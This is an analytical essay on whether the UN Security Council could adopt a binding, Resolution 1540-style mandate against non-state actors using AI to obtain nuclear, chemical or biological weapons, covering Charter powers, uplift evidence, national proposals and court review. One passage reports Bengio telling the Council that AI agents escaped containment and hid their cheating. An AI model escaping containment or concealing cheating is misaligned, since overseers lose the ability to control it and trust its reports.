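# A UN Security Council mandate modelled on Resolution 1540 to prevent AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction

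## Resolution 1540 and the proposal to copy it for AI

Resolution 1540, which the United Nations Security Council adopted on 28 April 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups and smugglers. Each government must pass its own criminal laws, guard dangerous materials and control what crosses its borders. In recent years a few governments and scholars have suggested that the Council do something similar for artificial intelligence, because AI systems could help people without specialist training make such weapons. The idea still lacks detail. Morocco put it to the Council in a single sentence in September 2025, and academic proposals differ on what states would have to regulate.

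### How the Security Council binds states

The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the other ten are elected for two-year terms. A resolution on any matter of substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member (a veto). A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to veto it can abstain, and the resolution can still pass.

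Much of what the Council issues creates no legal duty. A presidential statement, which all members must agree to, is weaker than a resolution, and many resolutions only urge or encourage states to act. Stronger resolutions rest on Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, which NTI's *UN Security Council* quotes, the Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists and then either recommend or decide what measures to take, up to the use of force. UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, but they may ignore its recommendations. Diplomats therefore pay close attention to the verbs in a resolution, because "decides" normally creates a duty and "calls upon" normally does not.

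A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that join it, and holdouts can stay out for decades. A Chapter VII decision needs no signature or ratification. Fifteen governments voted on Resolution 1540, and it bound all 191 states that then belonged to the UN. This reach appeals to those who worry about a single lax jurisdiction, but it also means that most states are bound by rules they had no vote on.

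The Council had used the method once before, in Resolution 1373, adopted within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. That resolution ordered all states to criminalise and suppress terrorism and its financing. It also gave rise to the Council's counter-terrorism machinery (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). International lawyers call this kind of resolution Council lawmaking because it imposes general and open-ended duties on all states, whereas the Council usually responds to one crisis in one place.

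### What the 2004 text requires

By 2004 three treaties dealt with weapons of mass destruction: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. All three are agreements between states. The Security Council meant Resolution 1540 to close the gap they left. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* identifies that gap as the possibility of non-state actors acquiring such weapons. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, a summary of a later Council session on the subject.

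The resolution's core is three paragraphs long, and the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints them in full. All three open with the verb "decides".

Paragraph 1 bars states from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state in the activity concerned. This includes companies, and government scientists when they do such work privately.

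Under paragraph 2, which concerns criminal law, every state must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of those same things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. The Council added the phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes", but the words "in particular" mean that a national law limited to terrorists would fall short. The paragraph also covers a smuggler who seeks profit and has no political aim. The Council supplied no model statute or scale of penalties, and states act "in accordance with their national procedures", so two countries can have very different laws and both comply.

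Paragraph 3 is the most laborious of the three for a government to carry out. It requires domestic controls to prevent proliferation, including controls over "related materials". A footnote defines these as materials, equipment and technology that could serve to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, provided that a multilateral treaty or arrangement, or a national control list, covers them. For all such items each state must develop and maintain:

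- measures to account for them and secure them during production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection;
- border controls and policing that can detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering;
- controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, with checks on the end user, controls on the financing and transport behind a shipment, and penalties for violations.

The resolution also contains softer provisions. The Council "recognizes the utility" of national control lists and calls upon states to draw them up when necessary. It invites states that are able to help to assist those that lack legal infrastructure, experience or money. It also calls upon governments to work with industry and inform it of its obligations. This provision would deserve stronger language in any AI version, since private companies build most of the leading models. In paragraph 5, the Council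 decides that nothing in the resolution alters the rights and duties of parties to the three weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the chemical weapons inspectorate.

Paragraph 4 set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, to report on how states carry out the resolution. The Council only "calls upon" states to present a first report to the Committee within six months, although Reaching Critical Will describes reporting as an obligation on all UN members. The Committee's original mandate was for two years at most, and the Council has had to renew it since, whereas the duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 have no end date.

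### Why AI looks like a similar problem

The argument for an AI counterpart starts with uplift, which is how much more capable a person is of carrying out a harmful task with an AI system than without it. If a chatbot can guide a novice through work that used to take years of training, more people could attempt a chemical or biological attack, and the newcomers would be the private individuals and small groups that Resolution 1540 addresses. If it only repeats what a search engine would have found, uplift is close to zero and the Council has nothing new to regulate.

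OpenAI's own assessment in late 2023 was close to the first description. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a plan for tracking dangerous abilities in its models, rated the risk of AI-assisted weapons creation as low. *New technologies and AI* (Punzi, 2024) explains that the rating was low because models could give people information similar to what they could get from conventional sources such as search engines. OpenAI expected to revise the rating as the technology advanced. The rating is now three years old, too old to serve as evidence about current systems, but it is still useful as a definition of what "limited uplift" would look like.

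The industry's position then changed. By August 2025 AI companies had acknowledged that frontier models without adequate safeguards could enable novices to create biological and chemical weapons, according to an opinion article in The Strategist, *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025). A month later Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts, told the Security Council that AI could lower barriers to developing both kinds of weapon, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told the Council that misuse, for example by bioterrorists, was one of two main risks from AI and that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous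 capabilities in biology, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*.

Governments have taken the possibility seriously enough to spend money and write rules. According to The Strategist, Britain gave its AI Security Institute a standing capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, the European Union recognised the danger in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the United States' AI Action Plan of July 2025 included screening and customer checks for companies that synthesise DNA. The American measure applies to a later, physical step in making a weapon rather than to the AI model.

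This evidence establishes that well-placed people believe in meaningful uplift, but it is weaker on how much there is. Bengio gave the Council no figure. The companies' acknowledgement concerns models without adequate safeguards, so it describes raw ability and is little guide to what a member of the public can get out of a commercial product. This condition matters less for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and, as The Strategist notes, their safeguards are easier to circumvent. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bengio conceded in September 2026 that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had validated the behaviour in question. But he was referring to AI agents that had escaped containment and hidden their cheating, which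 is evidence about whether developers can control their systems and does not show that a novice with a chatbot can make a weapon.

Besides knowledge, a would-be attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model supplies neither the materials nor the equipment. In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini favours new rules for AI but still assumes that non-state groups cannot easily acquire nuclear or chemical weapons. The hard part of making a nuclear device is obtaining the fissile material, which advice cannot produce. The uplift argument therefore looks most plausible for biological weapons, and a mandate that treated all three weapon types alike would have a weaker justification for nuclear and chemical weapons.

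If the uplift is real, however, the problem does resemble that of 2004. Private parties hold dangerous technology or material that has enormous legitimate uses, and a state that regulates well gains little if its neighbour does not. But a government can fence off and count fissile material or nerve agents, whereas AI models, as Nicolini points out, can be copied, transferred or leaked around the world at minimal cost. The ease of copying models strengthens the case for a rule that binds every state, because one careless jurisdiction could be enough for a dangerous model to spread. It also weakens the tools that paragraph 3 relies on, most of which are designed for objects that can be locked up or stopped at a border.

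### Who has proposed what

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, with a few informal sessions alongside, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea made an open debate on AI the main event of its Council presidency in September 2025, and Morocco raised Resolution 1540 at that debate on 24 September.

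Morocco had no seat on the Council at the time and spoke near the end of a long list of speakers. Its foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, was at another meeting, so a senior ministry official read the statement. Three of the statement's four points were about using AI to warn of conflict early, counter disinformation and manage environmental stress. The fourth was that the Council "could consider a similar approach to that of its Resolution 1540" for AI capacities that terrorist groups and other non-state actors might acquire. The quotation comes from the United Nations transcript, which is machine-generated and has no official status.

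In that sentence, "could consider" is a suggestion, and "a similar approach" might mean a binding resolution or something looser. The scope is also wider than weapons of mass destruction, because Morocco spoke of AI capacities in terrorist hands generally, which would include cyberattacks and propaganda tools. According to a press account by Moho Amer (2025), *Nasser Bourita Calls for the Responsible Use of AI*, Bourita urged the UN and its member states to consider a framework inspired by the resolution, but in the transcript the suggestion is addressed to the Security Council, acting in line with its mandate. The difference matters legally because the UN General Assembly, where all members sit, cannot impose duties of this kind.

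Among scholars, Punzi comes closest to proposing a binding mandate on AI and weapons of mass destruction. The paper proposes expanding Resolution 1540 to explicitly cover AI's influence on the development and spread of these weapons, with guidelines to help states implement the new provisions. Punzi finds two gaps in the existing text. The first is that an AI system can count as a "means of delivery" only if it was specially designed to deliver such a weapon, which excludes nearly all AI. The second is that the resolution seems to exclude dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. This second claim goes too far, because the definition of related materials includes technology that *could* serve a weapons programme, whatever its ordinary purpose, so long as a treaty, arrangement or national list covers it. The obstacle for AI is that a given model or capability may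 not be covered by any of these. Punzi also stretches the term "weapon of mass destruction" to include generative AI used for mass manipulation, which would be better left out of a mandate.

Nicolini also wants binding rules, and proposes either amending Resolution 1540 to include AI or having the UN adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies. However, the paper is about AI-enabled weapons such as autonomous drones and loitering munitions, with Libya as the case study, and it explicitly excludes the use of AI to help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It therefore supports using a UN resolution but offers little on how AI could help someone acquire those weapons.

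Other governments have mentioned Resolution 1540 and AI together without asking for a new mandate. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates, then an elected member, told the Council that the risk of non-state actors using AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction highlighted the importance of the existing 1540 system. It also called on governments and technology companies to develop safeguards and monitoring together. On this view, the resolution already provides the framework within which states should keep up with the technology.

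A larger body of work models AI governance on the weapons treaties and their inspectorates. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT with the IAEA, and the Chemical Weapons Convention with its own inspectorate, as the strongest precedents for enforceable AI commitments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that numerous scholars and practitioners have proposed IAEA-like institutions, among them Robinson, whose 2025 plan has the United States and China negotiate the beginnings of an international AI agency by 2028. The paper also describes a scheme in which serious violations go to a multilateral enforcement body, much as the IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council. In such designs the Council, or a similar body, enforces rules that states have negotiated elsewhere, whereas in Resolution 1540 the Council wrote the rules itself. The Strategist's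 article instead proposes national guardrails for AI developers and more work in the Australia Group, where states informally coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items.

The most prominent recent request came from industry. On 23 September 2026 France convened what Stanciuc, citing Security Council Report, describes as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei asked it to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) adds that he wanted states to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing. His proposal overlaps with the Moroccan idea in subject but is narrower, and it would resemble 1540 only if it took the form of a resolution rather than a treaty or political declaration.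 At the same meeting Britain promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20, the group of large economies, when it takes the chair in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". Two months later Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI and a multilateral risk framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He looked for the necessary cooperation to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and to its new scientific panel, which is meant to give them all the same evidence.

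Support for a true 1540-style mandate is narrower than the general alarm about AI and weapons suggests. The proposal takes its instrument from Morocco, most of its subject matter from Punzi, and its form from the three core paragraphs of the 2004 resolution.

The combined proposal is for the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII, to impose three duties on all states. First, they would have to refrain from supporting non-state actors that attempt to use AI to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Second, they would have to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from using AI for those ends and that punish attempts, assistance and financing. Third, they would have to establish domestic controls over "covered capabilities", a defined set of AI capabilities that give substantial help towards such weapons. These controls would include duties to secure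 the capabilities, limit who can access them, and control their release and their transfer abroad. A committee of the Council would collect national reports and track implementation. The duties would bind every UN member from adoption, without ratification or an expiry date, and each government would choose its own statutes and agencies. The mandate would not cover states' own weapons programmes, autonomous conventional weapons, disinformation or the loss of human control over AI.

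## The Security Council's legal power to make rules for all states

The proposed mandate would rest on four articles of the UN Charter. Article 39 lets the Security Council determine that there is a threat to the peace, Article 41 lets it impose measures short of armed force, Article 25 obliges member states to carry out its decisions, and Article 103 gives that obligation priority over obligations under other treaties. Few lawyers object when the Council uses these powers against a particular government or in a particular war, but since 2001 they have disagreed about whether it can use them to make general rules for all states. An AI mandate would add a further difficulty because the Council would be acting before any known attack.

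### From a finding to a duty

The Charter leaves "threat to the peace" undefined, and the Council has stretched the term well beyond armed conflict. Findings under Article 39 are fundamentally political, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), which gives the Council considerable latitude. The Charter's main rules on peace and security also concern effects, whatever the means used. The ban on force in Article 2(4), for instance, names no weapon. The Council is therefore not barred from addressing AI just because the Charter was written in 1945, before its drafters knew of the technology.

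The Council rarely cites Article 39 by number. In Resolution 1540 it made the Article 39 finding in the first line of the preamble, affirming that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. Omitting such a finding can draw objections. In 2002 and 2003 the Council passed Resolutions 1422 and 1487, which shielded some personnel on UN operations from the International Criminal Court for a year at a time. Talmon (2005) recounts in *A Biztonsági Tanács mint világtörvényhozás*, the Hungarian translation of his article on the Council as a world legislature, that many governments complained the Council had identified no concrete threat to the peace. Resolution 1422 passed unanimously, but Resolution 1487 received only twelve of the fifteen votes.

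Article 41 lists non-military measures such as interrupting trade, transport and communications. The list does not include passing criminal laws or licensing exports, but it is only illustrative, and the article's only limit is that the measures must not involve armed force. The appeals chamber of the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read the article this way in the *Tadić* case in 1995, as Musmeci (2023) notes in *Taking Stock*.

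Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Many Council resolutions mix decisions with requests, so WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls* goes too far in describing them as binding without distinction. Resolution 1540, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, contains both a decision and a request on illicit trafficking. In paragraph 3(c) the Council "decides" that states shall develop border controls and policing to combat trafficking, and in paragraph 10 it "calls upon" states to take cooperative action against it. A government with no border controls is in breach, but one that declines to join its neighbours in an operation generally is not. The words "acting under Chapter VII" appear above both paragraphs but do not make the request in paragraph 10 binding.

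The verb is strong evidence of what the Council meant, but it is not always conclusive. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, considered a resolution's wording, the debates behind it, the Charter articles invoked and the wider circumstances, and then treated as binding a paragraph that began with "calls upon". States have also disagreed openly about "demands", which the Council used in Resolution 2728 in March 2024 to call for a ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, records that the United States called the resolution non-binding, while China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen affirmed that it was binding. Drafters who want an AI mandate to create duties would therefore be wise to use "decides".

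Under Article 103, a state's duties under the UN Charter prevail when they conflict with its duties under another treaty. The ICJ relied on this rule in 1992, after Libya had invoked an aviation treaty to resist handing over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. The court took the provisional view that the Council's decision prevailed. An AI mandate would most likely conflict with trade agreements, if a state had promised to let software move freely and the mandate required it to restrict some transfers. The Council can also waive the Charter's priority, as it did in paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540, which leaves the three main weapons treaties unchanged.

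### The dispute over Council lawmaking

According to Marschik's *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2005), until 2001 even the Council's boldest measures, such as setting up war crimes tribunals and marking borders, responded to a conflict in a particular territory. Talmon shows how lawmaking differs by comparing two orders to freeze assets. The order in Resolution 1390 applied to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates, while Resolution 1373 used almost the same words for anyone who commits or attempts terrorist acts. Talmon considers the order in Resolution 1373 legislation because it names nobody, covers an unlimited number of cases and has no end date. Resolution 1540 shares these features, and an AI mandate would too.

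The case against such resolutions starts from the Charter's division of labour. Matthew Happold, whose 2003 article on Resolution 1373 Musmeci cites, regards the Council's role as "essentially reactive" and the Charter as a constitution that gives each UN body its own functions. The Charter assigns to the General Assembly the tasks of considering general principles of cooperation for peace (Article 11) and promoting the development of international law (Article 13). On this view the Council, like a police force, may override states' rights as far as a crisis requires, but it acts *ultra vires* (beyond its powers) when it lays down permanent rules of conduct.

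Musmeci agrees, and also objects that the Council imposed treaty rules on states that had not consented to them. When the Council adopted Resolution 1373, only four states had joined the convention against terrorist financing, but the resolution made several of the convention's provisions binding on all states immediately. Governments that had considered the convention and decided not to join now had many of the same duties.

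Defenders reply that nothing in Chapter VII restricts the Council to particular countries or temporary measures, and that terrorism has neither a fixed territory nor a foreseeable end. Talmon, as quoted by Musmeci, argues that the Council has to be able to address abstract threats as well as specific ones, provided there is a "genuine link" between its measures and the maintenance of peace. Hinojosa Martínez, after studying the Charter's history and states' reactions, also concludes that the Council can legislate. In 2004, Eric Rosand defended Resolutions 1373 and 1540 as an innovative use of existing powers and wanted states to keep wide freedom in implementing them.

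Part of this defence is practical. Paul Szasz, in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002), welcomed the new method because traditional lawmaking had, in words Musmeci quotes, "lagged behind the urgent requirements of the new millennium". But Musmeci also cites Szasz as saying that the Charter gives the Council no lawmaking powers, and notes that Rosand admits the strongest support for the practice is pragmatic. The power's usefulness does not prove that the Council has it. The defenders still have the stronger textual argument, because Articles 39 and 41 are very broad and opponents have to infer a restriction from the Charter's structure.

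Both sides can cite *Tadić*. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal that was trying him. The appeals chamber rejected this argument, but its judges remarked that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense, which helps the opponents. However, the judges were deciding whether only a legislature can lawfully set up a criminal court, and they added that the Council has a limited power to take binding decisions. Since the tribunal dealt with one region's wars, they had no reason to rule on whether the Council can impose open-ended duties on all states. They were firmer that the law binds the Council, finding nothing in the letter or spirit of the Charter that places it above legal limits.

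State practice has since given more support to those who defend the Council's power to legislate, at least on terrorism. Musmeci counts four more legislative resolutions between 2014 and 2019, adopted in response to Islamic State and to foreigners who travelled to join terrorist groups. More than 100 states endorsed Resolution 2178 in 2014, 66 sponsored Resolution 2396 in 2017 and 69 sponsored Resolution 2462 in 2019. Musmeci found a few complaints about drafting and cost in the meeting records, but no challenge to the Council's authority to legislate. Under the law of treaties, such "subsequent practice" can help to establish what a treaty means. Musmeci doubts that the Charter originally gave the Council this power, but therefore accepts that states have now agreed to its use against terrorism only. Resolution 1540 falls outside that agreement because many governments accepted it as an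 exception.

Wang is more sceptical and denies that the Council has any legislative power. Wang says the Council has largely refrained from legislating over the past decade, having learned from Resolution 1540, but this is hard to reconcile with the resolutions of 2017 and 2019. Wang still considers the existing resolutions binding, and classes them as *détournement de pouvoir*, the use of a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. In administrative law that is ordinarily a reason to annul an act, so it is an odd category for binding resolutions.

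Musmeci's restriction to terrorism is probably too narrow for weapons of mass destruction. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Council repeated that the proliferation of these weapons threatens the peace and reaffirmed the need to implement Resolution 1540 fully. The Council's view of its own powers is weak evidence, but governments have also acted on it. According to the WTO, several introduced export controls to comply. Hou (2023) also counts resolutions against migrant smuggling as Council legislation, alongside those on counter-terrorism and non-proliferation. An AI mandate limited to non-state actors and to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would stay close to obligations states have had for two decades, whereas a general resolution on AI safety would have no such record.

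### Finding a threat before an attack

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 in response to an attack that had just happened. It adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 without a comparable attack, and the preamble cites only a "risk" that weapons of mass destruction could end up with non-state actors. Because the Council treated proliferation itself as the threat, it did not have to show that any particular group was close to obtaining a bomb or a pathogen. Pakistan objected that the danger was not imminent but voted for the resolution.

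The Council also extended Article 39 to disease in 2014, when it determined in Resolution 2177 that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security. A threat can therefore exist without a weapon or a hostile actor. But the finding concerned the extent of an outbreak that had already killed thousands of people, and the Council imposed no Chapter VII duties, mainly urging governments to help. In Resolution 2532, it said only that the COVID-19 pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, which is the language of Chapter VI, the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement. It is hard to explain by law alone why a worldwide pandemic received a weaker finding than a regional epidemic.

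For AI, Resolution 1540 is the more useful precedent because it covers harm that has not yet occurred. The Council would also have some evidence to cite. Security Council Report, drawing on a 2025 report by the Secretary-General, notes that states have warned that AI could reduce the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons. Waiting is especially risky because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Security Council Report also notes that the risks of new technologies may become clear only after large-scale deployment, when they are harder to contain.

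This reasoning is too broad because it applies to many technologies besides AI. 3D printing, for example, may help people make firearms and perhaps hardware relevant to nuclear enrichment. If any technology that could one day assist a weapons programme were a threat to the peace, Article 39 would exclude very little. A defensible finding would need evidence of substantial uplift, so uplift is a legal question as well as a technical one. The case for such a finding is strongest for biological weapons.

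Much also depends on what the Council calls a threat. It could affirm that the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, including with the help of AI, threatens the peace, or it could say this of certain AI capabilities themselves. There is an argument for the second, bolder wording. A finding about misuse might seem to justify little more than criminal laws against would-be attackers, but the mandate's third duty would regulate developers who intend no harm, because the danger lies partly in the availability of their models.

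Resolution 1540 suggests that a finding about misuse can support controls on capabilities, so long as the controls make misuse harder. Its finding concerned the proliferation of weapons, but the Council also required controls over related materials, many of them held by honest companies. Basing the finding on misuse also avoids calling a model that is mostly used to design medicines a threat to the peace. Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007) defends non-proliferation as a subject for Council legislation because it is carefully delimited and closely linked to peace and security. AI capabilities in general would not meet those conditions.

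The narrower wording is also easier to defend politically. Russia has questioned how AI as an overarching theme relates to the Council's mandate. But in October 2024, all five permanent members accepted a presidential statement that scientific developments deserve more systematic attention in the Council where they affect international peace and security.

### Whether the measures are proportionate

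Musmeci argues that even after a valid finding, legislative resolutions must be proportionate and necessary. Proportionate here means appropriate to maintaining or restoring peace, and the Council need not try every milder step first. The availability of a slower alternative, such as a treaty, would therefore not be enough to make an AI mandate unlawful.

Supporters could add that the mandate authorises no force, names no offender and lets each government choose its own laws. Writing some laws looks like a small burden compared with a possible mass-casualty attack. The criminal prohibitions are the easiest part to defend, because nobody has a lawful interest in using AI to make a nerve agent.

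Controls on covered capabilities are harder to justify. They would burden researchers and companies that have legitimate purposes, and they would oblige many states with no advanced AI developers to build a licensing system for models produced in other countries. They may also fail if a dangerous capability becomes available on ordinary computers. A government would then have to choose between controls that achieve little and surveillance intrusive enough to make them work. If the controls no longer hinder weapons-making, the duty to impose them loses the link to peace that justified it.

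The lack of an expiry date makes this worse. Traditional Council measures last until they achieve their purpose. Talmon observes that the same is true in principle of legislative ones, but the fight against terrorism or proliferation has no foreseeable end. The physics of a nuclear bomb has changed little since 2004, whereas an AI capability that looks exceptional today may be common in two years. Requiring the Council to review the capability controls at fixed intervals would strengthen their legal basis more than a longer preamble would. The prohibitions on using AI to make the weapons could be permanent.

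### What courts can do

No court automatically reviews the Council's decisions. Only states can be parties to contentious cases at the ICJ, so a software company cannot sue there and nobody can sue the Council itself. Judges can still examine a resolution when it matters to a case properly before them, as the appeals chamber did in *Tadić*. The remaining checks are political. The Institute for International Law and Justice at New York University (IILJ, 2017) lists challenges through the General Assembly and refusals by one or more states to comply. In 1998, for example, African states declared that they would stop applying the Council's sanctions against Libya.

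In *Kadi*, European courts reviewed a Security Council sanction indirectly, through the EU regulation that applied it. A Council committee had put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets through a regulation that copied the list. He had seen no evidence and had no hearing. In 2005 the EU's lower court held that it could test the Council's measures only against peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on torture, that no state may set aside, and it found no violation. The European Court of Justice reversed that ruling in September 2008. It reviewed the regulation in full against the EU's own fundamental rights and annulled it as it applied to Kadi, but kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could fix the procedure.

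Gordon, in *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy*, says that European rulings of this kind found some Council enforcement actions inconsistent with international law. But the court in *Kadi* ruled only on the European measure, and said that annulling it would not call into question the resolution's primacy in international law. The EU's member states therefore still had to carry out the Council's decision, even though the regulation they had used to do so was unlawful.

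Courts would have more room to review measures taken under an AI mandate than they had in *Kadi*, because governments, rather than the Council, would choose which people or companies to target, as they do under Resolution 1373. In December 2006 the EU's lower court annulled a European measure against an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, because it violated the group's rights of defence and its right to a fair hearing. Musmeci explains that the court could do this because Resolution 1373 left the EU discretion and the EU itself had chosen to list the group.

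A developer who could not get permission to publish an open-weight model might likewise win a challenge to the national law or the licensing decision. The government would then need another way to meet its duty to the Council. If the mandate were worded as loosely as Resolution 1540, the government could usually find one, such as adding a right of appeal or narrowing the licence requirement. If the Council prescribed the controls in detail, the government might be unable to obey both the Council and its own courts.

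## Extending Resolution 1540 or adopting a separate AI resolution

Much of the proposed mandate is already law. The prohibitions in paragraphs 1 and 2 of Resolution 1540 (reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*) name no particular tools, so they cover someone who designs a pathogen with a chatbot as well as someone who uses a textbook. The third duty, to control AI capabilities themselves, would be new, because paragraph 3 of the 2004 resolution applies to a technology only once a treaty, an arrangement or a national control list covers it.

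The Council could pursue that addition in four ways.

| Route | Agreement needed | New duties for states | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the 1540 Committee on the existing text | No objection from any of the fifteen members | None | The Committee and its Group of Experts |
| A follow-up resolution that adds AI duties to 1540 | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, where the Council "decides" | The same Committee and experts, preferably with AI specialists added |
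| A new Chapter VII resolution with its own committee | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, where the Council "decides" | A second committee of the same fifteen members, with newly recruited experts |
| A non-binding text first, binding duties later | All fifteen members for a presidential statement; nine votes and no veto for a resolution | None until the later resolution | No dedicated staff at first |

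Committee guidance and presidential statements are weaker than a resolution but need wider agreement. A single elected member can block either of them, whereas the other members can outvote it on a resolution. A permanent member that is lukewarm about a resolution can abstain, but it has to agree to a presidential statement for the Council to issue one. The weaker texts may still be easier to get, because governments commit to less by accepting them.

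### What the Council has added since 2004

In paragraph 11 of Resolution 1540, the Council said it might "take further decisions" to implement the resolution. It has since adopted five main follow-up resolutions, all under Chapter VII, mostly to extend the mandate of the 1540 Committee. Resolution 1673 (2006) extended the mandate for two years. Resolution 1810 (2008) added three more and called for a comprehensive review of how states were implementing Resolution 1540. Resolution 1977 (2011) extended the mandate for ten years and provided for a Group of Experts and further reviews. Resolution 2325 (2016) set out the Committee's tasks in more detail, and Resolution 2663 (2022) renewed its mandate until 30 November 2032.

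None of the five resolutions gave states a new substantive binding duty. Their binding provisions concerned the Committee and its support, while states received requests. Resolution 2663, for example, encouraged states to submit voluntary action plans and name national points of contact, as Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes.

The language on technology follows the same pattern. Paragraphs 7 and 8 of Resolution 2325 and paragraphs 14 and 15 of Resolution 2663 deal with scientific advances. In each pair, one paragraph calls upon states to take these advances into account when they implement Resolution 1540, and the other asks the Committee to take note of how non-state actors might use them. Associated Press' *UN votes to press countries to stop terrorists getting nukes, other WMDs* (2022) likewise describes an appeal to the Committee and all 193 UN members. Punzi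 misreads the paragraph addressed to states as a warning about states that misuse scientific advances. Neither resolution names AI or lists any technology, and a government that considered AI but took no action would not be in breach.

The preamble to Resolution 1977 is more relevant to AI because it recognises a need to control "intangible transfers of technology", which fairly describes sending someone a model file. But a preamble does not create a duty either.

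The 2022 renewal suggests how hard it is to go further. Mexico, which chaired the Committee, circulated a first draft on 14 November. Russia objected to two parts of the fourth version, an annex on the experts' role and a paragraph on women's participation in the Committee's work. Mexico dropped the annex, but Russia still opposed the paragraph and proposed a rival text that only renewed the mandate. Russia withdrew that text after Mexico moved the point about women to the preamble, and the Council voted 15–0 on 30 November to renew the mandate. Members had also spent more than two months negotiating the report of the previous comprehensive review, disagreeing even on how to refer to new and emerging technologies. They settled on recommendations that Security Council Report calls fairly general.

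### The 2027 review

A follow-up resolution is timely because, under Resolution 2663, the 1540 Committee should hold its next comprehensive review before December 2027 and a second before its mandate ends in 2032 (United Nations, 2022). In December 2025 the Committee adopted a modalities paper setting out how the next review will run, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The review has to include open consultations, so governments outside the Council, such as Morocco, can raise AI on the record.

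The review ends in a report that all fifteen Council members must accept, and the Council would then have to adopt a separate resolution to make any recommendation binding. The Council could act sooner, but a government that wants to base its case on the review's findings will probably have to wait until 2028.

Even that may be optimistic. In August 2020 the Committee postponed the previous review until 2021 because of the pandemic, according to a letter listed in Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Non-Proliferation*. The review was still unfinished in February 2022, when the Council extended the Committee's mandate for a few months to allow more time. At that meeting, one member complained that the Council had "once again" had to settle for a strictly technical extension (UN Security Council, 2022). The Committee agreed on the report on 29 November 2022, one day before the Council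 voted on renewing its mandate.

During the 2022 review, the Committee's mandate was about to expire, so any permanent member could threaten to let it lapse. At the 2027 review, the mandate will have five years left. The Committee would therefore continue even if the Council rejected an AI text, but the text's supporters would have no deadline to force a decision.

### The case for leaving 1540 closed

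Supporters of Resolution 1540 have reason to worry that a negotiation over AI would spread to other issues. Council members who want tighter control of the 1540 Committee's experts could demand it in exchange for their votes, as the fate of Mexico's annex suggests. A resolution meant to add controls on AI might then also restrict the experts who are supposed to track those controls.

The risk that negotiating a follow-up would weaken Resolution 1540 is easy to overstate, because the resolution's open-ended duties would remain in force if the talks failed. Repealing or narrowing them would require nine votes in the Council and no veto from a permanent member. A follow-up resolution could also, like earlier ones, reaffirm the 2004 text and add new paragraphs without amending it. The 2022 talks left the Committee without a proposed improvement but did not reduce states' existing obligations.

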